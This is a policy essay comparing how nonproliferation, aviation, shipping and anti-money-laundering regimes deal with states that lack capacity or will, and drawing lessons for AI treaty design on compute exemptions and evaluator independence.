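Many governments disliked the method. More than a third of the UN's members took part in an open debate six days before the vote, and the resolution "was not easily adopted", according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. India, Pakistan and others objected that fifteen governments were making permanent law for every other country, which normally requires a treaty. Five of the fifteen had nuclear weapons and a veto over any later change.

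The legal answer is that states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions when they join the UN. Critics replied that states had accepted this power for particular crises, not for general legislation. According to the Council's record of the adoption meeting, France's delegate defended the process by saying that the sponsors had improved the text through dialogue and that the committee overseeing the resolution would take all its decisions unanimously.

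Small states also had reason to give the resolution low priority, even if the world would have been safer had they given it more. The chance that a weapons part will pass through a given small harbour in a given year is tiny, and the harm would probably fall on another country. The customs officers who would look for it already have to search for guns and drugs.

Imposing the duty through Resolution 1540 avoided the years of negotiation and gaps in membership of a treaty. The UK government still calls the resolution the only universal and legally binding instrument of its kind in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*. But negotiating and ratifying a treaty also teaches officials what is in it, and most governments never went through that process. In July 2026, 22 years after the vote, Gambia's defence ministry and the UN held a two-day workshop partly to make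 national officials more aware of the resolution, according to The Point's *Gambia strengthens national security framework through UN Resolution 1540 implementations* (2026).

### What the committee can see

The Council's fifteen members also make up the 1540 Committee, which keeps a matrix for each state, a long table where the committee's experts record the measures they can find for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The export control section, for example, has entries for legislation, licensing authorities and lists of controlled goods. The experts work mainly from the state's own reports and other official information, and the committee uses the matrix to identify gaps rather than to grade compliance.

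An entry for a law shows that the law exists, but not whether anyone has inspected a container. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a Japanese-Philippine forum in Manila in March 2026 where officials made a similar point. They said that licensing procedures and control lists are no longer enough to judge a system by, and that how well a state carries them out matters equally.

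UNODA reports that only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed export control legislation, although the region includes some of the world's busiest ports. After the committee's comprehensive review in 2022, the Council recognised that many states still needed help. The next review is due by December 2027, and the committee asked states to send new information for their matrices by the end of May 2026.

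States' first reports to the 1540 Committee were due in October 2004. More than 14 years after the vote on Resolution 1540, 182 states had sent one, according to the UN Security Council's record of a later briefing, and two experts had travelled to Mali to help officials draft theirs. The committee told the Council that Mozambique's report had brought the total to 185 by March 2022. Four years later the total was still 185, despite letters to the eight remaining governments and meetings with several of them.

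Nearly every state has submitted a first report, but a government could have done so in 2005 and changed nothing since. By August 2025 states had submitted 539 reports, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). Of these, 185 were first reports and 354 were updates, an average of fewer than two updates per reporting state in two decades. Only 39 states had written a voluntary plan for carrying out the resolution.

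### More offers than requests

The resolution did not create a fund. It invites capable states to answer requests for help from those that lack laws, experience or money. The committee circulates each government's request, and a state or organisation that has offered assistance may take it up but is not required to.

In October 2025 the committee listed 46 states and 20 organisations as possible helpers (1540 Committee, 2025). Its status report that June had recorded 33 requests to be matched with a helper, from 24 states, so there were twice as many helpers as requests. But many of the offers may be out of date. In 2024 the committee invited every UN member and 39 organisations to update them, and by August 2025 two states and one organisation had done so. The chair's briefing that month gave the number of requests but not how many had led to help.

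The small number of requests is odd, since the Council itself thinks many states need assistance. One likely reason is that a ministry without a specialist may not know what it lacks, and so cannot ask for it. Some governments may also have been discouraged because earlier requests achieved too little. In November 2024 the committee revised its procedure to exchange information and deliver help faster. It is doubtful that this will be enough, because UN bodies and regional coordinators who met in March 2026 said money for this work was increasingly scarce.

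Disputes among the great powers have weakened the committee further. In March 2026 it had no chair and only six of its intended nine experts, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Russia wants the experts to work under the committee's strict direction, while the United States wants them to have more freedom and complains that one Council member's opposition kept them away from regional meetings. After the 2022 renewal, the United States also blamed a single member for blocking stronger tools, as WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022) reported. The unanimity requirement, which France presented in 2004 as a protection for states, has also allowed one government to hold back advice that small states might have wanted.

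Regional coordinators can seek help for states without waiting for the committee. In February 2026, the Organization of American States, which includes the Caribbean island states, brought assistance providers together in Washington to identify which Latin American and Caribbean requests were still pending and avoid duplicating one another's projects. This saves a small island a good deal of correspondence, because one coordinator can approach several donors for several governments. A coordinator can also point out that better port controls catch guns and drugs, which gives a minister a local reason to support the controls.

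Costa Rica is a more detailed example of the method. The organisation's counter-terrorism committee ran a first workshop there in August 2025. Germany paid for a second in April 2026, where more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions worked to turn national priorities into a plan. Bringing so many offices together is an achievement, since responsibility for ports, chemicals, banks and hospitals rarely lies with a single ministry, but it is not yet evidence of better controls.

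The delivery company DHL also spoke at the workshop. DHL operates in more than 220 countries and territories and screens shipments, customers and suppliers against UN, American and EU sanctions lists, under the same policies everywhere. It may therefore still check a parcel leaving a country with no export control office. These checks are useful, but they cover only DHL's own business, and comparing names with a list will miss a smuggler whose name isn't on it.

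### Fewer duties for states with little uranium

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires states without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under this agreement, they must declare all their nuclear material and let IAEA inspectors verify the declaration. A small quantities protocol suspends much of the agreement for states with little or no nuclear material.

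Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022), in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*, explain the two conditions in the original text of 1974. The state could have no nuclear material in a facility, such as a reactor, and its total holdings had to stay below fixed limits. The standard agreement sets these at, among other amounts, ten tonnes of natural uranium and one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium. Enriched uranium counts towards that kilogram at less than its full weight. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent,

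counted weight = actual weight × 5 × *e*²,

where *e* is the enrichment as a fraction. A hundred kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent counts as 100 × 5 × 0.0016, or 0.8 kilograms, which is under the limit. A state could thus own enough fuel for a small research reactor and still qualify by weight. Putting the fuel into the reactor would disqualify it.

The original protocol suspended both the state's initial report on its nuclear material and the inspections that could have checked whether the state qualified. The IAEA granted the exemption as long as no information called the state's eligibility into question, but it had given up its main ways of getting such information. In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors decided that the protocol was too easy to obtain and suspended too much, and approved a stricter text.

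| | Original text (1974) | Revised text (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report on nuclear material | Suspended | Required |
| Inspections | Suspended | IAEA may inspect |
| Planned nuclear facility | Exemption continues until nuclear material enters the facility | Exemption ends when the state decides to build or authorise it |
| States, June 2025 | 13 | 86 |

The counts come from the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). These 99 states are just over half of the 191 with safeguards agreements, so exempting them lets the agency concentrate its inspectors where the material is.

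The remaining duties are light, but they take some work. If the revised text takes effect for a state on 10 March, the state owes its initial report by 30 April, and someone has to ask hospitals, universities and companies what they hold. The government also needs somebody to answer the IAEA's letters. Reducing a state's duties to these few evidently doesn't guarantee that it will perform them. At the end of 2021, a quarter of the states with these protocols had not named a responsive contact for safeguards, according to Mayhew and Pirnavskaia.

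The Board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one, because each had to accept the change in an exchange of letters. In April 2022, more than 16 years after the decision, 26 states still had the original version, but the number then halved in about three years. The director general, Rafael Grossi, had been pressing governments to switch, and the agency offered help with the paperwork and training. It had also stopped drawing conclusions about states with the old text, so it no longer vouches for their nuclear material. This affected 15 states for 2024, according to the IAEA.

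We cannot tell how much each of these measures contributed. Losing the annual conclusion has little effect on an island with no nuclear plans, so persuasion and practical help may have mattered more there. Some states did not respond to any of the measures. In June 2026 the EU (2026) and the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN, Vienna, in *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), were still urging the remaining states to update or give up their protocols.

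### Saudi Arabia's first reactor

Saudi Arabia signed its safeguards agreement in June 2005, three months before the IAEA Board tightened the rules. The agreement took effect on 13 January 2009 with the original small quantities protocol attached, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Saudi Arabia*. The country had no reactor at that time, so the protocol's exemption from most safeguards requirements suited its circumstances.

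In November 2018 the government announced that it had broken ground on a 100-kilowatt research reactor in Riyadh (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). The revised text would have ended the exemption once the government decided to build, but the old text still applied, and it kept the exemption in place because an unfinished reactor contains no nuclear material. The reactor was due to be ready by the end of 2019, but construction ran years late, which prolonged the exemption.

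The IAEA spent years asking Saudi Arabia to give up the protocol. In September 2023, with the reactor nearly complete, the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, announced that the kingdom would do so, according to The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*. A year later, VOA reported, he said that the kingdom had submitted the formal request that July and that it would take effect by the end of December. The IAEA lists the protocol as rescinded in 2024, about six years after the ground-breaking.

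None of this proves that Saudi Arabia hid anything. It kept to the agreement it had signed, and its reactor was small. Starting the reactor would have ended the exemption anyway, and the kingdom asked to leave the protocol before doing so. But outsiders had few ways to check. The Washington Institute argued in 2023 that the arrangement had long ceased to suit the kingdom's activities and stated intentions. The crown prince had just told Fox News that the country would have to get a nuclear weapon if Iran got one. The old protocol had suspended inspections, so they could not reassure a neighbour worried by that remark.

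The delay arose because the old text let the exemption run until the last moment, and only the state benefiting from it could end it sooner. Lack of means is a poor explanation, since Saudi Arabia could afford an accounting office long before it could run a reactor. Leaving the change so late is also impractical. Ahmad's essay on the Saudi case lists what the kingdom needed once the exemption ended, including a regulatory system, a national system of accounting for nuclear material, a first inventory and trained people. A government can build these during the reactor's construction, but hardly in the week the fuel arrives.

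The two regimes also differ in how easily they can be changed. The Security Council could rewrite Resolution 1540 for every state in one vote, if its members agreed. When the IAEA's Board found a serious flaw in the small quantities protocols, it needed the consent of each state concerned to fix it, and two decades later some still had not agreed. Requiring consent gives a duty legitimacy, but it also lets a state keep an outdated exemption.

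### Ending an exemption for AI

Some proposals for AI treaties would limit or register computing power, but most states have no computing centre large enough to train a frontier model. A uniform treaty would require Gambia to set up the same data-centre inspectorate as the United States. Gambia's inspectors would have nothing to inspect, and the likely result is another law with no staff to enforce it. Scaling these obligations to each state's computing capacity makes more sense.

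Exempting states with little to control would make less sense for risks that pass through a country. Resolution 1540 covers small ports because a smuggler can use one regardless of what the country produces, and a trader could likewise send restricted AI chips through a state that has no data centre of its own. An AI incident that began abroad can also harm people there. A state with no large computing centre should therefore still control the re-export of advanced chips and have someone who answers incident reports, but it could reasonably be excused from running its own inspectorate and testing laboratory.

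In return, the state would declare once a year that it has no data centre above an agreed size, name a contact, and allow outside inspectors to check. The 1974 protocol was flawed because it waived such inspections. Large data centres should be easier to check for than nuclear material, since a kilogram of plutonium fits in a small box, while a large data centre needs a power supply that the grid operator knows about.

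The lighter treatment should end when the government decides to build a centre above the agreed size or approves someone else's plan to do so, for example by granting a construction permit or a grid connection, whichever comes first. Waiting until the chips are running would repeat the mistake in the old protocol and leave less time to correct it, because companies can build a large data centre faster than Saudi Arabia finished its small reactor. Plans such as Ghana's for a US$250 million national computing centre should at least prompt a notification. A centre of that price may well fall below the agreed size, but the treaty body should know about it before anybody orders the equipment.

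The size limit would need regular revision because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power. The limits for uranium have stayed useful for half a century because the physics of a bomb does not change. If each state had to consent to a lower limit, those with the most to lose could keep the old one. The Montreal Protocol avoids this problem for chemicals it already controls by letting a large majority of parties tighten the limits for everyone. An AI treaty could do the same, and could make each exemption lapse after, say, three years unless the state applied again. A government that never answered correspondence would lose its exemption, which it kept under the IAEA's old protocols.

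## Shared and hired inspectors in aviation and shipping

A state with no uranium can reasonably be excused from most nuclear inspections, but even a small state that registers aircraft or ships has something to inspect. Aviation and shipping rules therefore still require these states to carry out inspections, but let them find inspectors elsewhere. Neighbouring states often share aviation inspectors, while many states leave most ship inspection to private companies paid by the shipowners.

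### The duties and the audit

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, the state that registers an aircraft certifies that it is fit to fly and licenses its crew. Other parties must accept these certificates if the state applies at least the international minimum standards. An aircraft certified in Kenya can therefore land in Mumbai without Indian certification. States around the world rely on each other's inspections in this way, which is safe only if the first inspector did the job properly.

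The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, has audited states since 1999. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* lists eight "critical elements" of a national oversight system. The first five are an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with enough money and people, qualified technical staff, and guidance and tools for inspectors. The other three are the tasks of licensing, surveillance (continuing inspection of licence holders) and fixing the problems inspectors find.

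Auditors work through a list of questions, 790 of them in the 2020 edition, and calculate

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

A state with 600 applicable questions and 420 satisfactory answers scores 70 per cent. Questions about building aircraft don't count against an island that builds none, so the audit's scope depends on the state's activity. But every applicable question has the same weight, so a missing procedure for amending regulations can lower the score as much as a missing inspection plan. ICAO therefore also calculates separate scores for the most urgent questions and for the last three elements.

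ICAO reported in July 2026 that the world average had reached 69 per cent in 2025, well short of its target for every state to reach 75 per cent by 2024 and 85 per cent by 2026. The table gives regional scores for the end of 2024. The overall column is a simple average of the eight elements, which differs slightly from ICAO's own method.

| ICAO region | Overall | Aviation law | Qualified staff | Surveillance | Fixing problems |
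|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 77 | 85 | 67 | 77 | 70 |
| Middle East | 75 | 84 | 63 | 68 | 61 |
| South America | 73 | 78 | 66 | 62 | 64 |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 66 | 75 | 64 | 58 | 57 |
| Asia and Pacific | 66 | 69 | 57 | 63 | 57 |
| Western and Central Africa | 63 | 83 | 61 | 48 | 36 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 61 | 74 | 60 | 46 | 38 |

Western and Central Africa scores almost as high as Europe for its laws but only about half as high for fixing problems, so comparing laws alone would miss most of the difference. Both African regions have improved by about 19 points overall since 2014. In Western and Central Africa, the scores for law and surveillance each rose by about 14 points, so inspection still trails legislation by about the same margin.

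The scores can also fall. ICAO compared 89 repeat results with the previous ones and found that 50 were higher, by an average of 21 points, and 39 were lower, by an average of 15. Because they can fall, the scores are more informative than the WTO's implementation rate for customs reforms, which rises when a deadline passes. But some results are old, and ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) quotes the official in charge of the audits as wanting to explore a time limit on results.

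A causal link between better scores and fewer crashes is harder to establish. ICAO reports a strong correlation between oversight and accident rates, but states with good inspectors also tend to have newer aircraft and better airports. Fatal accidents have fallen since the audits began, but aircraft technology has also improved over that time.

### What a bad result costs

ICAO cannot fine a state or ground its airlines. If auditors find that a government is letting an airline fly without meeting the minimum standards, they can record a "significant safety concern". ICAO alerts other governments and makes the concern public if the state does not resolve it. Anyone can look up a country's latest score in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*.

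Governments with large markets impose the penalties, and the Flight Safety Foundation has described them as acting essentially as watchdogs. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so or sell seats jointly with American carriers. It tests the national regulator against ICAO's standards, not American rules, according to AviTrader (2023). If a country fails, the FAA puts it in Category 2, and its airlines may keep their existing US routes but cannot add new ones, as the FAA (2020) explained when it downgraded the Eastern Caribbean.

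The EU has gone further since 2006 by publishing a list of airlines that may not fly there. It can ban every airline certified in a country if it distrusts that country's regulator, as it did with Tanzania in June 2025.

Unlike the health regulations, these measures give a government a commercial reason to act on an audit. But a country whose airlines fly only to neighbouring states has little to lose from them. The penalties also don't provide inspectors, and ICAO considers the lack of qualified experts the main reason states fail to build effective oversight.

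### Inspectors on loan

Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda founded the Civil Aviation Safety and Security Oversight Agency (CASSOA) in 2007, and it now has eight members. According to CASSOA (2023), the agency drafts model regulations, runs a common examination system for aviation staff and arranges for states with spare inspectors to lend them to states with too few. It advises and coordinates, while national authorities still issue the certificates. Mweni (2025), in *Overview of the East African Civil Aviation Safety and Security Oversight Agency*, reports plans for the agency to take on more operational work within three years and lists late contributions from members and high staff turnover among its problems.

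The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) hires inspectors from a regional pool when a member needs them. Tuvalu might need an airworthiness expert for only a few weeks a year, so paying for those weeks makes more sense than employing someone full-time. New Zealand, Fiji, Australia and Papua New Guinea can lend specialists on request, according to PASO's *Audits and Inspections*. The inspectors report their findings to the national authority, which has to act on them. The arrangement depends on travel, and COVID-19 restrictions stopped most on-site audits.

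ICAO's *Basic Information About RSOOs and Other Mechanisms* covers 14 regional bodies. It lists only two, the EU's aviation agency and a body of former Soviet states, as working at the highest of its three levels. Most of the others mainly advise, unlike the EU's AI Office, which can enforce rules itself.

*Follow-up Study for the Development and Implementation of a Strategic Plan* (Konzali, Foillard and Zizi, 2025) explains some of the difficulty the African bodies had. It found that many member states did not pay what they owed. The southern African body had only one expert in most of the few disciplines it covered, so a single resignation could end its work in a field. Some bodies relied on experts from their members' authorities, which risked further burdening the offices the bodies were meant to relieve. Governments also agreed on common regulations but failed to adopt them at home,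 which makes it harder for an inspector from one country to work in another.

Membership of a regional body does not guarantee good safety oversight. Tanzania belongs to two, yet the EU banned its airlines 18 years after it helped to found one of them, CASSOA. Divided attention does not explain the ban, because Konzali and colleagues found that Tanzania concentrated on CASSOA. Fiji is not among the PASO members on ICAO's list, yet its score rose by more than 15 per cent after 2019 and reached 76.25 per cent, according to FBC News. A small state can evidently build a good authority of its own if it has enough air traffic to justify one.

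Pooling inspectors also does not ensure that each member state has been examined. By the end of 2024, ICAO had never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen, and all except Yemen belong to a regional body. ICAO has begun to assess the regional bodies, but only if they volunteer and pay. Its 2024 assessment of CASSOA covered the first five critical elements, which suits an advisory agency but provides little information about inspections.

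### One rating for six countries

Antigua and Barbuda has tried a deeper form of pooling, sharing one regulator, the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA), with five other members of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States (OECS). The country's record begins before the ECCAA existed, but the islands already had a weaker joint office then, so the record cannot be used to compare a national regulator with a shared one.

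The United States downgraded the old office to Category 2 in June 1996. In March 2006, Searchlight (2006) quoted Ralph Gonsalves, prime minister of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, celebrating the chance to expand flights to American territory under the new authority. The governments date the return to Category 1 to 2007. The rating lasted until May 2020, when the FAA put all six countries back in Category 2. Antigua and Barbuda was still in Category 2 in December 2025, according to Antigua News Room's *Fernandez Says Antigua Preparing for Critical Aviation Audit* (2025).

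The better rating followed the creation of a stronger regional body, which later lost it. The FAA reviewed the authority in 2019 and made 14 recommendations, according to the OECS's *Communiqué* (2020). The governments had completed 11 before the downgrade, and the other three required new legislation, Caribbean News Global reported. Although the governments shared inspectors, each still had to change its own law. Antigua.news' *Antigua and Barbuda, OECS aims to regain top airport rating* (2024) reported that one unmet requirement was to free the authority from direct political influence.

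Charles Fernandez, Antigua and Barbuda's aviation minister, told parliament that every country under ECCAA, the shared regulator, must reach the standard before any can return to Category 1. A government that has done its share must therefore wait for the others. ch-aviation reported that Montserrat, a British territory and OECS member, escaped the downgrade because the United Kingdom oversees its aviation.

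The penalty seemed mild at first because it affected only two existing routes, both flown by the regional airline LIAT from Antigua to nearby American islands. But LIAT collapsed in 2020, and its successor needs new permission to fly there. Gaston Browne, the prime minister, now calls the rating the only obstacle to those flights, according to The Daily Herald's *LIAT eyes servicing US territories once FAA Cat. 1 status restored*. The rating has not been upgraded in six years, which suggests that even a commercial loss may not lead several parliaments to act quickly.

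### Transferring responsibility for leased aircraft

A state that delegates work to a regional body remains responsible for it, and ICAO warns that the state needs enough staff to act on the body's reports. Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention, in force since 1997, however, lets one state transfer some of its responsibility to another.

Suppose a leasing company registers an aircraft in Ireland and rents it to an airline in Kenya. Ireland must oversee an aircraft that may never land there, while Kenya oversees the airline. Under Article 83 bis, Ireland can transfer specified duties to Kenya, including airworthiness and crew licensing. The parties to the amendment, 180 according to ICAO, must recognise the transfer once they know about it. Ireland is then no longer responsible for those duties, although ICAO (2026) still expects it to monitor Kenya's oversight.

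This helps a small state with many foreign-operated aircraft on its register, but not one whose own airline flies leased aircraft, because the duties move to the airline's home state, which then needs more inspectors. Governments have also used the article carelessly. According to ICAO, most agreements that auditors reviewed transferred none of the duties the article covers and described only inspections that the airline's state already had to carry out.

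Dividing the work also creates a risk that oversight will fail when relations break down. In March 2022, Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates of planes it had registered for Russian airlines because sanctions prevented it from overseeing the aircraft properly.

### Shipowners who pay their inspectors

Ships also carry the nationality of the state that registers them, known as the flag state. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires the flag state to control the ship's technical condition and ensure that qualified surveyors examine the ship. The world's three largest registries by tonnage are those of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. The Marshall Islands has about 40,000 people and could not survey thousands of ships with its own civil servants.

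Private companies based in Virginia manage both registries. The two flag states authorise classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register, Bureau Veritas and the American Bureau of Shipping, to carry out most technical surveys. These organisations began by rating ships for insurers and now also write technical rules for hulls and machinery. A surveyor checks the hull, engines and safety equipment, and the society issues the certificates on the flag state's behalf. SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, allows this delegation, but the government must still "fully guarantee the completeness and efficiency" of the survey.

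The shipowner chooses a classification society from those the flag state has approved, and pays it. A surveyor who demands expensive steel repairs may therefore lose a customer to a more lenient competitor. Owners can also change flags, so the registry has a similar reason not to be too strict.

The societies reply that their business depends on their reputation. Insurers, banks and oil companies want a ship to have a respected society's approval, and a society would lose that respect if ships it had approved kept sinking. This does restrain the societies, but slowly, because a neglected tank can corrode for years before anyone outside the company learns that a surveyor was too lenient.

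### The *Erika* and the *Prestige*

The *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker registered in Malta, broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999. It was carrying about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, roughly 20,000 of which polluted the sea and coast. French investigators found severe corrosion in the ship's structure. A surveyor from the Italian classification society RINA had seen corrosion the month before the sinking but let the ship continue to trade, with a closer examination due in January.

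French courts convicted RINA of pollution, along with the ship's owner, its manager and Total, the oil company that had chartered it. RINA argued that it shared Malta's immunity because it had acted for the Maltese state. The courts rejected the argument, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. If RINA had won, it would still have earned the fee, but responsibility would have stayed with a government that never saw the corrosion.

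The *Prestige*, a 26-year-old tanker registered in the Bahamas, suffered hull damage in a storm off north-western Spain in November 2002. Spanish authorities ordered it away from the coast, and it broke up six days later. It released about 63,000 tonnes of oil. The American Bureau of Shipping had surveyed the ship that May. Spain sued the bureau in New York and lost in 2012, when an appeals court found too little evidence that the bureau had acted recklessly.

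In both cases, the owner chose and paid the inspector on whom the flag state relied, and the coastal states that suffered the damage had no say in the choice. Neither case proves that a surveyor knowingly approved an unsafe ship to keep a customer, and the *Prestige* might have survived if Spain had offered it shelter. The different verdicts also gave the classification societies an uncertain financial incentive to be careful.

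### A second look in port

When a ship enters a foreign port, that country's government can inspect it. European states began coordinating these inspections in 1982 under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which Canada later joined, and other regions have copied it. Inspectors examine a ship's certificates and condition, and can detain it until the owner repairs serious defects. They inspect risky ships more often and can ban ships they repeatedly detain.

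The Paris group also ranks flags on white, grey and black lists, using three years of results. Under the method it used for many years, it assumed an acceptable detention rate of 7 per cent and allowed for chance. With *N* inspections, a flag reached the black list if its detentions exceeded

0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*).

Changing the plus signs after 0.07*N* and 0.5 to minus signs gives the most detentions a flag could have and stay on the white list. A flag with 1,000 inspections went on the black list at 84 detentions and the white list at 56 or fewer. A flag with 50 inspections went on the black list at seven detentions, but a single detention kept it off the white list. The formula avoided blacklisting small flags on little evidence, but left many of them on the grey list.

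Liberia and the Marshall Islands have spent many years on the white list, which shows that a state can delegate nearly all its surveys and still have a fleet that performs well. Their registries employ or hire inspectors to check ships separately from the classification societies. A place on the white list attracts owners because it means fewer port inspections, so a registry has a commercial reason to turn away bad ships, which partly offsets its interest in collecting fees.

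But port inspections have limits. Inspectors boarded the *Erika* several times in its last years without discovering how weak it was. Inspectors usually have only a few hours and cannot enter tanks full of oil. They also cannot check ships that avoid their ports. Many of the old tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil have done this since 2022, often while registered in states with little experience of supervising tankers.

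After the two spills, governments sped up the phase-out of single-hull tankers. The EU created a maritime safety agency to help inspect the classification societies, and a 2009 regulation lets the European Commission fine them up to 5 per cent of their turnover or withdraw their recognition. A code in force since 2015 sets out how flag states worldwide should authorise and monitor the societies. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, made its audits of member states compulsory in 2016. These audits check whether a flag state supervises the societies it uses, but the IMO doesn't publish percentage scores by country, so shippers and journalists can't compare governments as they can in aviation.

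Tankers caused about 36 spills of more than seven tonnes a year in the 1990s and about six a year in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, an industry body that helps respond to spills. Compulsory audits can't explain much of this drop, since most of it came before 2016 and spills had been falling since the 1970s. Double hulls, better navigation and the fear of having to pay huge damages probably all helped. Shipowners still choose and pay the classification societies, as they did before the reforms.

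### Who pays, who chooses and who can object

| | Shared aviation inspectors | Classification societies |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Mostly member governments, with some fees and donors | Shipowners |
| Choice of inspector | National authority or regional body | Shipowner, from the flag state's approved list |
| Main threat to independence | Ministers who control budgets and laws | Owners who can take their business elsewhere |
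| Outside check | ICAO audits with public scores, US and EU restrictions | Port inspections with public rankings, IMO audits |
| Work left to the state | Issue certificates, enforce findings, pay on time | Approve, audit and, if necessary, drop a society |

The shipping model is much cheaper for a poor government. It can even make money, since shipowners pay registration fees as well as the cost of surveys, whereas African aviation bodies struggle to collect their members' contributions. The advantage of shared aviation inspectors is that an airline cannot replace one it finds too strict, but governments can underfund them or ignore their findings.

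A treaty need not adopt both features of the shipping model. Shipowners could pay a levy while the flag state, or several states together, assigned the surveyor. Owners would object that they might get a slower or less skilled classification society, and a state acting alone could lose ships to other flags. That risk would be smaller for a group of large port states, because ships need their ports.

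AI developers that hire their own outside evaluators are in much the same position as the *Erika*'s owner. A treaty could let developers pay but have a pool of states choose the evaluator, since a pool is less open to pressure than a single ministry. An equivalent of port inspection would be harder to arrange. Port officials get access to a ship because it has arrived in their port, but an AI model never has to enter one, so any plan to certify states for AI would have to give their inspectors access in some other way.

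Both transport regimes also show that a state can manage with very few experts, but not with none. A flag state doesn't need to employ a surveyor for every ship, but it needs someone who can read a survey, notice that work on a corroded tank has been put off until January, and order the ship to stay in port. That person also needs a minister who will back the order when the owner threatens to change flags.

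## Money-laundering rules and the evidence on capacity versus will

Scholars still disagree about whether governments break commitments because they are unable to keep them or because they are unwilling, partly because the two can look alike from outside. A flag state may fail to enforce shipping rules because it has no surveyor to send, or because a minister overrules the surveyor. The rules against money laundering, the disguising of criminal profits as honest income, offer more evidence on this question than most regimes. Assessors grade each country's laws and results separately, and a bad grade can drive foreign money away.

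The international rules against money laundering come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989. Under its 40 Recommendations, a state should make money laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and freeze terrorists' assets. The state should also have a financial intelligence unit, an office that studies the banks' reports and passes leads to investigators. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow the Recommendations, which are not a treaty and so do not need ratification.

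### One grade for laws, another for results

Experts from several governments evaluate each country, either for the FATF or for one of nine regional bodies that use the same method. They first rate "technical compliance", how far the country's laws and institutions meet each of the 40 Recommendations. They then rate "effectiveness" on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities prosecute money launderers and whether criminals can hide behind companies. A country that requires companies to name their owners but never checks the names could do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness.

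FATF (2022) combined the ratings of 120 countries. The table gives the average share of ratings in the top two of four grades.

| Countries | Laws | Results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76% | 21% | 55 points |
| FATF members | 85% | 43% | 42 points |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% | 59 points |

The gap between countries' grades for laws and their grades for results is somewhat exaggerated, because the FATF raised the grades for laws when a country passed reforms after its evaluation, but did not update the grades for results. On the Recommendation about assessing risks, for example, such reforms raised the share of countries with good grades from just over half to 75 per cent. Some countries' results may also have improved, but their grades would not reflect this.

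FATF members, which are mostly large economies, lead the rest by 12 points on laws and 29 on results. This is consistent with weak administrations being able to pass a law but struggling to apply it. However, the members, which include some of the world's largest financial centres, also fall short on more than half of the outcomes, and a lack of money could explain this for only a few of them.

The timing of some of the work suggests that governments did it to satisfy the assessors. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds finished a national study of their money-laundering risks in the year before the assessors' visit, which left agencies little time to act on it. The FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach to passing laws. Outside assessment can evidently lead countries to comply only on paper, though here the second set of grades makes this visible.

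### Getting off the grey list

A country that fails half of the 40 Recommendations, or gets the lowest grade on six of the 11 outcomes, can face a special review. If it does not improve, the FATF agrees on an action plan with its government and adds it to the grey list, a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. The blacklist contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

By 2022 the FATF, by its own count, had publicly named more than 80 jurisdictions, and over 60 of them had made the required changes and left the process. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in 2019 that listed states were quicker than others to make terrorist financing a crime. The Basel Institute on Governance, which publishes an index of money-laundering risk, also credits listing with helping some weak performers catch up in technical compliance. But it calculates that average effectiveness worldwide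 fell from 30 per cent in 2021 to 28 per cent.

A country needs more than a new law to leave the list. Four African countries left in October 2025, and FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) describes what each had done to qualify.

| Country | Problems identified | Staff and money | Use of existing powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | February 2021 | More staff, training and budget for the financial intelligence unit, more resources for supervisors | Pursued confiscation of criminal assets, sought more help from foreign investigators |
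| Mozambique | October 2022 | More staff for the unit, resources for supervisors and for collecting data on company owners | Showed it could investigate cases using financial intelligence |
| Nigeria | February 2023 | None mentioned | More investigations and prosecutions, penalties for hiding company owners and for undeclared cash at borders |
| South Africa | February 2023 | None mentioned | More investigations of complex laundering, more police requests for financial intelligence, penalties from all supervisors |

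Nigeria and South Africa seem to have relied mainly on institutions they already had, and did so within three years of being listed by the FATF. This suggests that before the listing they lacked the will, or at least had other priorities. Burkina Faso and Mozambique also had to hire people. If their own treasuries paid, they could have hired earlier, but if donors paid, they did lack the means. The FATF's announcement does not give the source of the money.

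Monaco is an easier case to judge because it is one of the richest places in the world. It spent more than two years on the list, and its reforms included giving its financial intelligence unit and prosecutors more resources, which its government could have afforded at any time.

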